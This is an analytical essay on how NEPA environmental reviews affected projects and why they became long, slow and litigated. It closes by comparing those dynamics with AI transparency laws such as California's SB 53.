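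Oil wells on federal land allow a different comparison. The Bureau of Land Management, which controls drilling there, used to write at least an environmental assessment (EA) before it approved a new well. In 2005, to speed up approvals, Congress excluded several kinds of well from review, mainly those in fields where companies had already found oil or gas. *NEPA and the Energy Policy Act of 2005 Statutory Categorical Exclusions* (Capone and Ruple, 2017) examined all 176 drilling decisions that the Bureau's office in Buffalo, Wyoming, completed from 2011 to 2014. The office permitted 1,268 wells in that period through exclusions and EAs and wrote no EISs, so the study added 13 EISs for large drilling projects in Colorado, Montana, Utah and Wyoming. It compared how much ground companies would clear or dig up for roads, well pads, pipelines and other facilities under exclusions, EAs and EISs.

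| Level of review | Decisions | Average wells per decision | Acres disturbed per well | Acres of road per well | Acres of pad per well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Categorical exclusion (commonest type) | 77 | 3.6 | 8.31 | 3.34 | 4.03 |
| Environmental assessment | 82 | 11.7 | 4.45 | 1.71 | 1.70 |
| EIS | 13 | 3,619 | 2.70 | 0.70 | 1.90 |

The road and pad figures cover only the decisions that gave a breakdown, so they don't add up to the totals.

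A well excluded from review disturbed nearly twice as much ground as one with an EA, and three times as much as one in a project with an EIS. The figure for excluded wells is probably too low, since 33 of the 77 exclusions left out pipelines, power lines or other equipment that a working well is likely to need. Capone and Ruple blame piecemeal planning. A company that can get quick approval for a few wells at a time has little reason to plan shared roads and storage for the whole field.

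Project size could explain much of the gap, however. A company that drills thousands of wells in one field will share roads between them whatever the law requires. The comparison between exclusions and EAs is less affected, because both groups came from the same office in the same years, but the EA projects were still three times larger and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual threshold (p = 0.055). The article also puts the disturbance from all 13 EIS projects together at about 23,400 acres but gives 55,150 acres for the largest alone. The per-well figure implies roughly 127,000 acres in total, so the printed total is probably wrong.

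A third method is to follow a project through its own review. Ruple and Capone (2016), in *NEPA—Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate*, compared the harm that each of the 13 drilling EISs predicted for the original proposal with the harm predicted for the version the agency approved. Ruple and Tanana (2020), in *Debunking the Myths Behind the NEPA Review Process*, report that predicted ground disturbance and nitrogen oxide emissions each fell by 24 percent. Fine and coarse particles fell by about as much, with weaker statistical support, while sulphur dioxide and carbon monoxide fell by only 5 percent.

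Ruple and Tanana suggest that agencies may have concentrated on the pollutants of most local concern, since the air in these areas generally held far less sulphur dioxide and carbon monoxide than the national limits allow. Ruple and Capone accept that other laws, new technology and changing economics explain part of the reduction, but they don't think these explain all of it.

Ruple and Capone, in *NEPA, FLPMA, and Impact Reduction*, found a similar pattern in sixteen land-use plans from the same four states. The plans became significantly more protective during review, mainly through tighter conditions on how companies could use the land's surface, with no significant change in jobs or the pace of drilling.

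All of these comparisons are between forecasts, and none uses measurements taken on the ground. The samples are small, and for the drilling projects the researchers used one-tailed tests, which look only for reductions and so reach significance more easily. John Ruple, a University of Utah law professor who defends NEPA in print, is an author of every study described so far in this part of the evidence, so independent replications would be useful.

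### How a study can change a project

Some of NEPA's influence comes through the specialists it led agencies to hire. Section 102 requires agencies to draw on the natural and social sciences when they plan, so the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and dredges rivers, needed biologists as well as engineers. Serge Taylor studied the Corps and the Forest Service in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984) and concluded that the specialists had influence largely because of pressure from outside groups, which in turn relied on what the specialists wrote. Suppose an engineer plans a road through a marsh and a staff biologist objects. The engineer could ignore the objection alone, but the biologist can add that a conservation group will spot the marsh in the published study and may sue. The route is easy to change while it is still on paper, so the engineer changes it.

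A change like this happens before the agency publishes anything, so studies that compare a draft EIS with a final one miss it. It also depends on whom the agency hires. In *Social Impacts, Politics, and the Environmental Impact Statement Process*, Friesema and Culhane (1976) wrote that most EIS writers came from the natural sciences. One official joked that a team studying the social effects of coal mining could answer most of its questions by finding out "whether a cowboy can shovel coal". The EISs often promised new wildlife habitat or better landscaping, but Friesema and Culhane knew of only one that even hinted at a remedy for a social harm.

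Friesema and Culhane had read several hundred EISs and taken part in about 100 of the reviews, usually by sending in comments. Their evidence is broad but impressionistic, and they were judging a process they had participated in. They thought the science in the statements was poor but the political process around them was useful. An agency has to send its draft to other agencies and the public, print the comments it receives and respond to them. Critics use this process to expose weak assumptions that the agency would rather not discuss.

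One example is the Forest Service's 1974 draft assessment for a ski resort at Mineral King, a valley in California's Sierra Nevada. To estimate how many local skiers the existing slopes couldn't serve, the agency had to subtract the third who went out of state and then the places that existing slopes offered. Instead, it subtracted the existing places first and then took a third off the remainder. If local skiers had wanted 100 places and existing slopes had offered 60, the right answer would have been about 7, but the agency's method would have given 27. The actual error overstated unmet demand by 600 percent, and the correct figure was far below the planned size of the resort. Culhane and the Sierra Club both wrote to the agency about the error in March 1975. Disney, the developer, never built the resort, and Congress added the valley to Sequoia National Park in 1978. But opponents had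 been fighting the plan since the 1960s, so the two letters can't explain much of that outcome.

In *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment*, Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues (2025) reviewed a larger set of 108 EIS processes spanning 22 years and recorded whether the agency changed the project and what reason it gave. Agencies altered the alternatives in 78 processes and credited public comments in 69 of those. They changed the plans for reducing harm in 45 processes and credited comments in all 45.

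These numbers come from the agencies' own explanations, and an agency about to defend its decision in court has good reason to say it listened to comments. The figures also don't entirely fit together, since Stava and colleagues report substantive changes due to comments in 62 percent of cases overall but changes to alternatives alone in 64 percent. A "change" can be anything from a moved access road to a different project. In EISs for water and energy projects, each kind of impact gets nearly the same attention in the final version as in the draft, whatever commenters stress.

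Comments from state game departments and federal wildlife agencies carry more weight than others because they come from people with expertise and no obvious reason to exaggerate, and a plaintiff can later use them in court. Nelson's *Pluralism and the Environment Revisited* examines the role of these commenting agencies in lawsuits and notes that some courts kept reviewing NEPA decisions closely even after the Supreme Court had ruled that NEPA imposes no duty to protect the environment. *NEPA as a political tool* (2025), a post on Legal Planet, a blog by environmental law professors, explains that the public can also use a published study to apply political pressure, which can change the outcome where the statute itself cannot.

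Commenters can respond more usefully when the agency has studied real alternatives. The agency must compare its preferred plan with other ways of meeting the same goal and with doing nothing, and must explain why it dropped the options it didn't study. For oil and gas, the important alternative was often directional drilling, in which a company drills several wells at an angle from a single pad. It can cost more than drilling vertical wells, so companies have little reason to propose it themselves. In several of the 13 drilling EISs, agencies added such an alternative after the public asked for it. Ruple and Tanana credit the shift with a 13 percent cut in permanent ground disturbance, which no pollution statute required.

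Ruple and Capone also found that EISs with a wider range of alternatives had larger reductions, and that most of the reduction came between the draft and the final EIS, when agencies respond to comments. That timing is fairly good evidence that the review caused some of the reduction. The link with the number of alternatives is weaker evidence, because a controversial project probably attracts both more alternatives and more pressure to cut the harm.

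NEPA studies also inform decisions under laws that do set limits. Suppose an EIS for a shopping centre maps a wetland and describes a smaller design that would avoid it. The developer needs a Clean Water Act permit to fill the wetland, and the Army Corps may not issue one if a practicable, less damaging alternative exists. The EIS has already described that alternative, so the developer will struggle to argue that there isn't one. Langberg (2014) describes agencies using an EIS to anticipate industrial waste rules and Clean Water Act requirements before the permit stage, and Legal Planet makes the same point about agencies that have a legal duty to protect public land. In all these cases the binding requirement comes from the other statute, and no such statute protected the mule deer of the Methow Valley.

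### The mitigated finding

A project's sponsor can also avoid an EIS by reducing the expected harm enough to get a "mitigated" finding of no significant impact. For example, a company might need a federal permit for a warehouse that would fill ten acres of wetland. The agency starts an EA and concludes that losing ten acres would be significant, which would require an EIS. The company then moves the loading yard, cutting the loss to two acres, and promises to restore four acres of damaged marsh nearby. The agency decides that the remaining harm is not significant and issues the finding, which ends the review without an EIS.

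The company agrees to this because an EIS takes so much longer than an EA. Ruple and Tanana give one to eighteen months for an EA and a median of 3.6 years for an EIS. *Toward a smarter NEPA* (Karkkainen 2002) calls the EIS an accidental "penalty default", the legal term for a rule so unattractive that people will do something useful to escape it. Congress meant the EIS to inform decisions, but companies and agencies ended up trying to avoid it, partly by doing less damage.

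This comes close to a safety standard. No official tells the warehouse company how many acres it may fill, but the company faces years of delay if the harm exceeds some level, so it has a reason to stay below that level. Unlike a true standard, the threshold is vague, and the agency that wants to approve the project is usually the one that decides where it falls. A sponsor that is willing to wait can also exceed it. The incentive is only as strong as the EIS is burdensome. If Karkkainen is right, the page limits and two-year deadlines that Congress added in 2023, and the deference that the Supreme Court ordered in *Seven County*, have weakened the pressure to cut harm by making the EIS less burdensome.

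The other weakness is that the agency only has to predict that the harm will fall. NEPA doesn't require anybody to check afterwards whether the company restored the marsh or whether the restored marsh holds water. An agency that formally abandons the promises behind a mitigated finding must write an EIS, but that helps only if somebody notices. Karkkainen concluded that there is no assurance that the real effects stay below the threshold. According to Legal Planet's *New CEQ Guidance on NEPA & Mitigation* (2011), agencies and developers don't always carry out the mitigation plans, and when they do, the agency may not monitor the results or let the public see them. In January 2011, four decades after NEPA became law, the Council on Environmental Quality issued nonbinding guidance advising agencies to make firm commitments with measurable targets, and to monitor and report on them.

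The Wyoming oil wells suggest that such a threshold can lead companies to count less of the ground they disturb, as well as to disturb less of it. One type of exclusion applied only if a well disturbed less than five acres, and the Buffalo office used it 15 times. In ten of those cases, the paperwork left out pipelines or other equipment that the well might need, which the operator could ask to add later. Five of those ten wells already came to more than four acres without it. Capone and Ruple don't accuse the operators of misrepresentation, but they note that the operators had a clear incentive to leave things out.

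Nobody knows how common either response is. Ruple and Tanana cite government estimates that about 95 percent of NEPA decisions are exclusions, 5 percent are EAs and less than 1 percent are EISs. At around 50,000 decisions a year, that is about 2,500 EAs and at most a few hundred EISs. Ruple, Pleune and Heiny observe that scholars have studied the EISs almost exclusively. The research has therefore largely ignored projects that changed, or claimed to change, to avoid an EIS. NEPA may well have had its biggest effect on the environment through EAs, but there is no reliable count of the mitigated findings among them or of the promises that companies kept.

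The same lack of follow-up makes it hard to know how accurate EIS predictions are. *Forecasts and Environmental Decisionmaking* (1987), by Culhane, Friesema and Janice Beecher, audited 239 forecasts from 29 EISs. It found few that were plainly wrong, but fewer than a third were clearly close to what happened, and many were too vague to check. Some of the methods were very poor. For a scenic road in New Mexico, a federal agency estimated the boost to local business from a postal survey that only 5 percent of merchants answered. It also multiplied the road's full capacity by what a tourist spends in a day, which assumed that every car would bring new visitors to the region. Friesema and Culhane said it was unusual that they could see how the agency had reached its figure. Other forecasts can't be checked because the project was never built, including the conflicting estimates that the Methow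 Valley ski resort would reduce the valley's deer by 15 percent or by more than half.

### Did agencies write the statements to justify choices they had already made?

Many critics have doubted that NEPA's assessments changed what agencies decided. Friesema and Culhane quote an environmental lawyer, R. Hansen, who complained in 1974 that agencies often wrote environmental impact statements (EISs) after they had made the basic development decisions. Houck (2001) blamed the arrangement itself, which asks agencies to review their own projects under constant pressure from road contractors, oil producers, timber companies and others who want those projects built. Ortolano and Shepard (1995) give the process some credit for forcing a hard look at the effects and for helping affected people coordinate. They also report the objection that the textbook account of impact assessment ignores politics,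 and they cite Culhane's remark that critical writing on the EIS had consistently documented its failures.

Some of the record fits what these critics would expect. Friesema and Culhane found that the typical EIS justified the project mainly by economic benefits, which it asserted with little argument. According to Ruple and colleagues, the Fish and Wildlife Service prepared more than 130 EAs on protecting species and their habitat before 1983, and every one ended in a finding of no significant impact. Those measures were meant to help wildlife, so the findings may all have been right, but a review that always reaches the same answer does little to inform a choice.

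Projects change more during review, though, than we would expect if the EIS were only a justification. Agencies changed the alternatives in 78 of the 108 EISs that Stava and colleagues read. Sponsors may pad their first proposals so that they have something to give away, and studies of drafts can't distinguish those concessions from real improvements. These studies also miss everything that biologists and engineers settled before the draft appeared, which would make NEPA look weaker than it is. Nobody has measured either bias, so the 24 percent figure could be too high or too low.

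The critics have a stronger case about whether projects get built at all. Agencies picked a new preferred alternative in about a fifth of the EISs for which Stava and colleagues could tell, and even that didn't necessarily mean dropping the project. Of the 82 EAs in the Buffalo office, one ended with the agency refusing every well. The 13 drilling EISs reduced the disturbed ground by about a quarter but the number of wells by less than 1 percent.

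## Why did NEPA documents become long and slow?

NEPA reviews became far longer and slower than anyone planned for in 1970. The earliest environmental impact statements (EISs) ran to fewer than ten typewritten pages, and agencies sent them to Congress without drawing a challenge, according to *Much more than you ever wanted to know about NEPA*, a critical guide from the Center for Growth and Opportunity, a free-market research centre. Final statements from 2013 to 2018 averaged 661 pages, plus 1,042 pages of appendices, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Length of Environmental Impact Statements (2013-2018)* (2020). Congress had barely changed the statute in between. Critics blame lawsuits for most of the growth, while NEPA's defenders blame thin budgets, other permits and project sponsors.

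### Lawsuits over what a study left out

After *Strycker's Bay* in 1980, a court could not reject a federal project for harming the environment, but it could still cancel the approval because the EIS had left something out. An opponent of a logging project or a road therefore had to search the EIS for a gap, such as a species nobody had surveyed or an alternative the agency had dropped without explanation. If the judge thought the gap was serious, the agency usually had to redo that part of the EIS, and could then approve the same project again.

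Once a court had faulted one EIS for omitting an effect, officials elsewhere had a reason to cover that effect in theirs. Almost nothing pushed them to cut, because a challenger could sue over a missing topic but practically couldn't sue over useless pages. This led to defensive documentation, in which officials write pages mainly to survive a lawsuit, whether or not those pages are needed for the decision.

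The agency also rarely pays for the extra pages. When a company needs a permit, it normally pays the consultants who write the study, while the agency has to defend the study in court, as the Center for Growth and Opportunity points out. Liscow (2025), in *Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure*, puts the median length of a suit that succeeds on at least one point at 2.5 years. Suppose a section on bats would take two weeks to write and would lower the chance of such a defeat by one percentage point. It would save about nine days on average but take fourteen to write, so it would slow projects down overall. The agency's lawyer would still have good reason to ask for the section, because the lawyer would have to explain its absence to a judge.

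The environmental assessment (EA), which the Council on Environmental Quality designed as the short form, grew in the same way. The Council's 1978 regulations required an EA before an agency could find that a project had no significant impact, so agencies could now lose in court over a flawed EA too. In 1991 a federal court issued an injunction against the Energy Department until it fixed its EA on transporting spent nuclear fuel. According to the Center, EAs now run to hundreds of pages and often take up to two years. Liscow adds that many agencies study alternatives in an EA more thoroughly than the rules require, to reduce the risk of losing in court.

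Agencies also write far more EAs than EISs. In one study, the Council counted between 11,308 and 13,205 EAs a year from 2012 to 2015, while agencies finish only 100 to 300 EISs a year. The Center calculates that if an EA is half as long as an EIS, EAs account for about thirty times as much paper. That length ratio is a guess, but most of NEPA's paperwork probably concerns projects that agencies expect to do no significant harm.

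Opponents of a project can gain from a lawsuit even if they lose it, because the suit delays the project's benefits and raises its costs. If the delay is long enough, prices may change or supportive politicians may leave office, and the project may no longer be worthwhile. Liscow describes sponsors who pay to avoid such delays, for example by putting a highway underground with a park on top. NEPA's defenders and critics can disagree about whether these concessions are benefits or costs of the review.

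Critics of NEPA favour examples like the Smokey Project, a Forest Service plan for thinning and controlled burning on about 7,000 acres of a California forest. The Breakthrough Institute, a think tank that campaigns to reform NEPA, describes the case in *The Procedural Hangover*. The Service finished its EA in 2012, and an environmental group sued in September 2013 over the northern spotted owl. In February 2017 a judge agreed that the Service hadn't looked hard enough at the owl's habitat or at alternatives, and stopped the work. The Service supplied more information, the judge lifted the order in March 2018, and an appeals court sided with the Service in June 2019. In 2020 the largest fire in California's history burned the whole site.

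The Breakthrough Institute accepts that nobody can determine how much the thinning would have helped. The lawsuit also may not have caused all of the delay. The only order against the project that the Institute describes came in 2017, so the Service had more than three years before then when the court had not stopped it. The Service may have held back because of the pending suit or for unrelated reasons.

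### How long, and how slow

For decades, the Council on Environmental Quality's regulations said that an EIS should normally be under 150 pages, or under 300 for an unusually complex proposal. Only 7 percent of final EISs from 2013 to 2018 were 150 pages or fewer, but the Council's count included summaries, lists of preparers and other material that the limit didn't cover. When the Council counted only the main text of final EISs from 2018, it found that 19 percent were within 150 pages and 51 percent within 300.

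A few enormous documents also pull the average up. The median final EIS had 447 pages, but four statements for a national emergency-communications network averaged more than 5,600 each. An EIS grew by an average of 86 pages between draft and final. Most of the added pages were public comments and the agency's replies, so some of the length comes from the consultation that NEPA is meant to produce. Liscow reports that EISs grew from about 400 pages in the late 1970s to about 1,700 today, including appendices.

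According to the Regulatory Transparency Project's *Why Environmental Reviews Take So Long*, another critical account, early reviews took weeks, but the average review took almost three years by 1998 and more than five in 2016. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Update to the Regulations Implementing the Procedural Provisions* cites an increase of 39.5 days a year from 2000 to 2018, a total of nearly two years.

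The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2018)* (2020) found that 1,276 EISs took an average of 4.5 years from the public notice that starts the process to the final decision. That average is the most quoted figure for how long an EIS takes. The median was 3.5 years, a quarter took less than 2.2 years, and a quarter took more than six. Agencies spent 58 percent of the time reaching a draft, before the public had a text to comment on.

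Reviews have since become faster. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives a median of 2.2 years for EISs finished in 2024. Part of the apparent drop comes from a change of method, because the newer method stops counting at the final EIS, and agencies typically take about another three months to issue a decision. Measured the same way, the median was 3.2 years for 2010 to 2018 and 3.6 years for 2019, so the improvement is still large.

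There are no comprehensive government-wide timings for EAs and exclusions, which make up about 99 percent of reviews. The Council cites an average of 9.6 months for Transportation Department EAs that started and finished between 2021 and 2023. The true average is probably longer, because that sample leaves out EAs that started in the period but were unfinished at the end of it.

### How often opponents sue

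Deutsch, in *The National Environmental Policy Act's First Five Years*, counted almost 500 federal court cases on NEPA between 1970 and 1975, or about 100 a year. Ruple and Race (2020), in *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden*, counted 1,499 suits from 2001 to 2013, or about 115 a year. The two counts aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that opponents sued about as often when EISs were new as when they ran to hundreds of pages. In the meantime, the number of past rulings that a cautious agency had to satisfy had grown.

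New NEPA suits fell from 138 in 2001 to 96 in 2013, while reviews kept getting slower. The yearly totals are consistent with two explanations: a critic of NEPA could argue that the extra pages were preventing lawsuits, and a defender could argue that lawsuits weren't what made the reviews slow.

Ruple and Race's best-known estimate is that opponents challenged only about one in 450 NEPA decisions in court. They had to estimate the number of decisions from the number of environmental impact statements. Their method implies about 2,560 environmental assessments a year, but the Council on Environmental Quality counted more than 11,000. If the Council is right and environmental assessments make up about 5 percent of reviews, the rate is closer to one in 2,000.

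Neither rate is much use to someone planning a pipeline, because nearly all those decisions are exclusions for minor or routine actions. Between 2005 and 2013, court rulings on the adequacy of final EISs equaled 16.1 percent of the number of final EISs, and courts held 6.9 percent of final EISs inadequate. These figures leave out suits that settled or that the plaintiffs withdrew. According to yearly counts in the same article, agencies lost 130 of 312 adequacy rulings in that period, or 42 percent. The government's coding looks unreliable, since it shows 47 such rulings in 2011, none in 2012 and nine in 2013. Still, an agency lawyer in 2008 had good reason to worry about losing a challenge to an EIS.

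In other studies, agencies won more often. The Breakthrough Institute's *Understanding NEPA Litigation* found that they won about 80 percent of 387 appeals between 2013 and 2022. In the Institute's larger collection of more than 1,400 cases, which includes trial courts, judges found a legal flaw and ordered a remedy in 26 percent of rulings. The results differ partly because the 42 percent figure covers only rulings on the document itself and leaves out cases that judges dismissed on grounds such as standing.

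The median case in the Institute's larger collection took 19 months, and 7 percent of projects spent more than six years in court. Ruple and Race cite a median of 23 months from another study, or 18 months when the government won. The Institute's earlier report gives a much longer figure, 4.2 years, but this is measured from when the agency publishes its document, which can be long before anyone sues, to the end of the appeal. The Institute treats this time as delay, although a project can legally go ahead during a NEPA suit unless a judge blocks it. Lenders may still hesitate to fund a project while it is in court.

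The environmental law professor Eric Biber has criticised both Breakthrough reports. He objected in Legal Planet's *Collecting useful data on NEPA* that the first covered only appeals, though most cases begin in a trial court and some never go further. He wrote in Legal Planet's *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025) that the second still misses cases that settle or never reach the legal database the researchers searched. Those cases may well be shorter. He also argues, correctly, that a low success rate doesn't show that suits are frivolous. If agencies settle or repair their weak cases, those that reach judgment will be mostly strong ones.

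Biber also objects that a study of litigated projects can't detect how the threat of a suit affects other projects. The Institute for Progress, which wants to cut NEPA back, agrees, and complains that the law's defenders ignore how the risk of litigation slows every project, including those never challenged in court. The Foundation for American Innovation accepts Ruple's data and argues that they support reform. All sides therefore agree that the main effect of litigation may lie outside the litigation data, but they make different assumptions about that effect.

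### Other reasons for delay

If lawsuits were the main reason for long, slow reviews, the agencies that opponents sue most might be expected to write the longest and slowest EISs. In the table below, the last column divides an agency's share of all EIS lawsuits by its share of all EISs, so 1.4 means its share of lawsuits is 40 percent larger than its share of EISs. The page counts come from the Council, and the other two columns come from Ruple and Race, who took the lawsuit ratios from an earlier study.

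| Agency | Median pages, final EIS (2013–2018) | Median years from notice to decision (2010–2017) | Lawsuit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and Wildlife Service | 364 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Forest Service | 365 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| Federal Energy Regulatory Commission | 479 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Bureau of Land Management | 840 | 3.8 | 1.0 |
| Department of Energy | 690 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Army Corps of Engineers | 544 | 5.2 | 0.5 |
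| Federal Highway Administration | 437 | 6.9 | 0.3 |
| All agencies | 447 | 3.6 | 1.0 |

The two agencies with the most suits relative to their output write the shortest statements, and the agency with the fewest is by far the slowest. Ruple and Race suggest that hurrying invites lawsuits, but the evidence is thin. The relationship is not statistically significant (p = 0.21), the Energy Department is quick and seldom sued, and the Fish and Wildlife Service is slow and sued most of all. The kind of project probably matters more. In the Breakthrough Institute's larger collection, forest management drew more suits than any other type of project, and in its earlier set of appeals, ten groups brought 67 percent of the forest cases. The Highway Administration may also be slow partly because it is trying to avoid suits, in which case that effort helps explain its low ratio of suits to output.

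Ruple and Race also warn that a 23-month lawsuit could erase the time saved on an EIS. That could happen to a single project, but if one EIS in six ends in a ruling and each suit takes 23 months, litigation adds an average of about four months per EIS. Doubling that rate would add another four months, so an agency that cut a year from every review would still save time overall, as long as the shorter reviews didn't also lose in court much more often.

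Adelman, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Dispelling the Myths of Permitting Reform and Identifying Effective Pathways Forward*, make the fullest case for other causes. They point to agencies with too few staff or the wrong expertise, policies that vary between regional offices, and old computer systems. They also argue that people blame NEPA for delays caused by other laws. Agencies commonly use the NEPA review to coordinate a project's other requirements, such as wetland permits and endangered species consultations, so a wait for any of these can look like a slow EIS. State and local rules cause more trouble, and local opposition is growing. A large solar farm on private land in Texas usually needs no federal review, while a copper mine on public land in Arizona can hardly avoid one. Two of the four authors, Engels and Mergen, worked on several of the cases they cite while at the Justice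 Department.

In a study of critical habitat maps, those with a NEPA review took 93 fewer days on average than those without. The comparison is too weak to prove that NEPA speeds anything up, but it suggests that an added procedure doesn't necessarily add time.

Applicants can also cause delay. A company may change its design, run out of money or stop answering letters, and the Council on Environmental Quality included that time in its figures for how long reviews take. The Council did not adjust for pauses because agencies have never tracked them consistently, and it did not try to identify their causes. It also left out the work some agencies do before they publish the opening notice, which can make their reviews look faster than they were. The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends regulation, concludes from its own review that environmental reviews are rarely the primary cause of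 delay. The Council's data can neither confirm nor refute that conclusion.

The incentive to write defensively is well understood, and people who have worked with NEPA readily describe it, but nobody has measured how many pages of an EIS are defensive. The Council lists possible lawsuits as one of several reasons for length, along with complexity, the needs of several agencies sharing one document, and the practice of merging the EIS with plans that other laws require.

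Biber suggests a better approach, in which researchers would take every proposed project in an important category, such as transmission lines, and record which kind of review each went through, how far it got and whether anybody sued. This would still miss projects that sponsors never proposed. A House bill from January 2025 would at least require the Council to publish yearly figures on lawsuits, page counts and review times, according to congress.wiki (2025).

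### The cuts since 2023

The limits that Congress wrote into NEPA in 2023 cover environmental assessments as well as environmental impact statements. An agency has one year and 75 pages for an environmental assessment. Agencies must also report every missed deadline to Congress each year, and the Council on Environmental Quality combines their reports into one submission. Appendices don't count towards the page limit, so an agency worried about a court challenge can still write at length by moving detail, such as its analysis of bats, into an appendix.

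Much larger changes followed in 2025, which Xuereb calls the start of NEPA's most consequential retrenchment. She traces some of the political support to the "abundance" movement, whose members, many of them Democrats, want faster construction of housing and clean energy. On his first day in office, President Trump ordered the Council to propose withdrawing the regulations that had governed NEPA practice since 1978. The withdrawal took effect in April 2025, and the Council made it final in January 2026. At the end of June 2025, several departments replaced their own procedures, and some moved most of the detail out of binding regulations into handbooks they can change more easily. The Interior Department had already adopted emergency procedures for energy and mining projects that allow about 14 days for an EA and 28 for an EIS.

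These measures act on the length and timing of the documents. The Supreme Court's deference in *Seven County* weakens agencies' motive to add pages as a defense against lawsuits, because an omission is now less likely to lead a court to overturn an approval. The SPEED Act, which the House passed in December 2025, would weaken it further. It would cut the time opponents have to sue from the general limit of six years to 150 days, and would generally keep an approval in force while the agency repaired a faulty study. The shorter deadline might change little, since the Breakthrough Institute found that the first challenge typically arrives within six months anyway. Leaving approvals in force would matter more, because challengers would gain much less from delay, and sponsors would therefore face much less pressure to offer improvements.

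There is little evidence so far on what the cuts have done. Most of the recent gain in speed came before them. The median time for an EIS fell from 3.6 years in 2019 to 2.5 in 2021, two years before Congress set the deadlines. In 2024, 59 percent of EISs still took more than two years, but agencies had begun many of those before the law changed, and the Council said it was too early to measure the deadline's effect. In the appeals courts, agencies won 71 percent of the NEPA cases decided on substance in 2025, or 81 percent counting partial wins, according to the National Association of Environmental Professionals. That is close to the earlier rate, though some of the 2025 rulings came before *Seven County*.

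The quality of the faster reviews is harder to judge. In May 2025 Interior approved the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah after an 11-day review, and it will take years to learn whether the review missed anything. Interior also no longer requires its bureaus to publish a draft EIS for comment, although most of the reduction in harm in the drilling EISs came after the draft.

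## Would the same forces act on AI developers?

Much of NEPA's effect, good and bad, came from the risk that agencies would be sued and then delayed. California's SB 53 and the laws that followed it require a document but create neither risk, so NEPA's record is an uncertain guide to their effects.

### When a company judges its own product

An AI developer that writes a transparency report reviews its own product, whereas the Forest Service didn't own the ski resort it assessed on Sandy Butte. Some agencies do assess their own projects, as the Army Corps does with its dams, and Houck blamed that arrangement for much of NEPA's weakness. But even the Corps has to consult other agencies and publish their objections, as the Forest Service did with the state's much higher estimate of deer losses. An AI developer may hire outside evaluators, but it chooses them, and SB 53 doesn't require it to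 publish an estimate from a critic or a public agency.

A company also needs no approval to release a model, so opponents have no approval to ask a court to cancel, as they can with a railway. Only the Attorney General can seek penalties under SB 53, and a penalty doesn't take the model off the market. Colorado's new AI law also leaves enforcement only to the state's attorney general, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Business groups such as the American Council for Capital Formation (2026) complain that NEPA projects often face one lawsuit after another even when the agency finishes its review on time, but AI developers face nothing similar under these laws. The difference has narrowed somewhat because *Seven County* made NEPA suits harder to win. Lazarus (2025), in *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta*, suggests that Congress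 may have contributed to that ruling by amending the statute two years earlier.

A weak assessment doesn't delay an AI model's release. An agency has to finish its EIS before it decides, but a developer can publish its SB 53 report on the day of release and risks only a small fine if the report is inadequate. The most useful side effect of NEPA's slowness is that a company may shrink a project, such as a warehouse, to avoid the years of delay an EIS would bring. AI developers have no such reason to scale back under SB 53.

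Some of the most useful NEPA studies informed laws that set limits, such as the wetland rules. Similar laws apply to AI that companies use for hiring or lending. Selbst, in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), gives the example of an employer whose model rejects a disproportionate share of one group. Under US employment law, the case may turn on whether the employer could have used a less discriminatory model. To decide that, a judge needs to know which data the company used, what else it tried, and why it trained the model to predict sales figures rather than, say, length of service. Companies had no legal incentive to record any of this, and an impact assessment would give them one.

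Less substantive law applies to a frontier model than to many projects reviewed under NEPA. No US statute sets an acceptable chance that a model will help somebody make a biological weapon. A developer that reported a high chance would face ordinary negligence law and, in Europe, the possibility that the European Commission could order a recall, but it wouldn't need a permit like the one required to fill a wetland. Catastrophic AI risk is legally closer to the mule deer in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council*, which no statute protected.

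Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Culhane and the Sierra Club spotted the error in the Mineral King assessment by redoing the Forest Service's arithmetic. Readers can't do that if a developer reduces weeks of testing to a one-sentence claim that the model gives little help to weapon makers and redacts the details. Some of that secrecy is justified, since a full account of how a model helped with a weapon might help somebody build one.

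Finally, an AI system may change much more after its release than a dam does after an agency approves it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, compare AI developers with banks rather than drug makers. What a drug maker does after a drug leaves the factory doesn't usually make that drug more dangerous, whereas a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight. A developer can fine-tune a released model, connect it to new tools or let it use more computation on each question, and any of these may change what it can do. Risks can also come from combining models, for example a skilled autonomous agent that doesn't know how to make a pathogen and a much weaker model that does.

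This makes it hard to say when a new assessment is due. Reporting every small change would be unworkable, but a rule about "new models" could miss a large change that the company doesn't call a new model. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that developers report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they have found, and in between whenever they make a decision likely to add a lot of either. An EIS forecast under NEPA may take decades to check, but a developer on this schedule could compare its prediction about misuse with what users did in the first few months.

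### Why it may be safer to say less

NEPA makes it risky for an agency to leave something out, but an AI company's lawyer worries more about promising too much. Suppose the safety team wants the company's framework to promise two weeks of testing by outside biologists before each release. SB 53 doesn't require that test, so the company risks no penalty by leaving the promise out. If it makes the promise and then releases a model after nine days of testing, it has broken its own framework and risks a penalty. Someone who sues after an accident can also quote the promise. The lawyer will therefore suggest "appropriate testing, with outside experts where warranted". The biologists may still test for two weeks, but the public no longer has a commitment it can check.

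AI documents are therefore less likely to grow as long as NEPA's did, at least for the same reason. They are more likely to be too vague. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover, so a company can't skip any of them, but it can address each in general terms. The incentive to be vague may be weak, because the fines are small and some companies want a reputation for candour. It should grow if legislators raise the penalties for broken promises without also specifying what companies must promise.

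Europe's rules may work differently because the Commission can demand more information about a large general-purpose model and fine its developer. A developer may therefore face more trouble for disclosing too little than for disclosing a lot, and the Commission could play the role that plaintiffs played under NEPA. But most of the documentation would go to the AI Office, so a developer might write a detailed account for regulators and a cautious one for the public.

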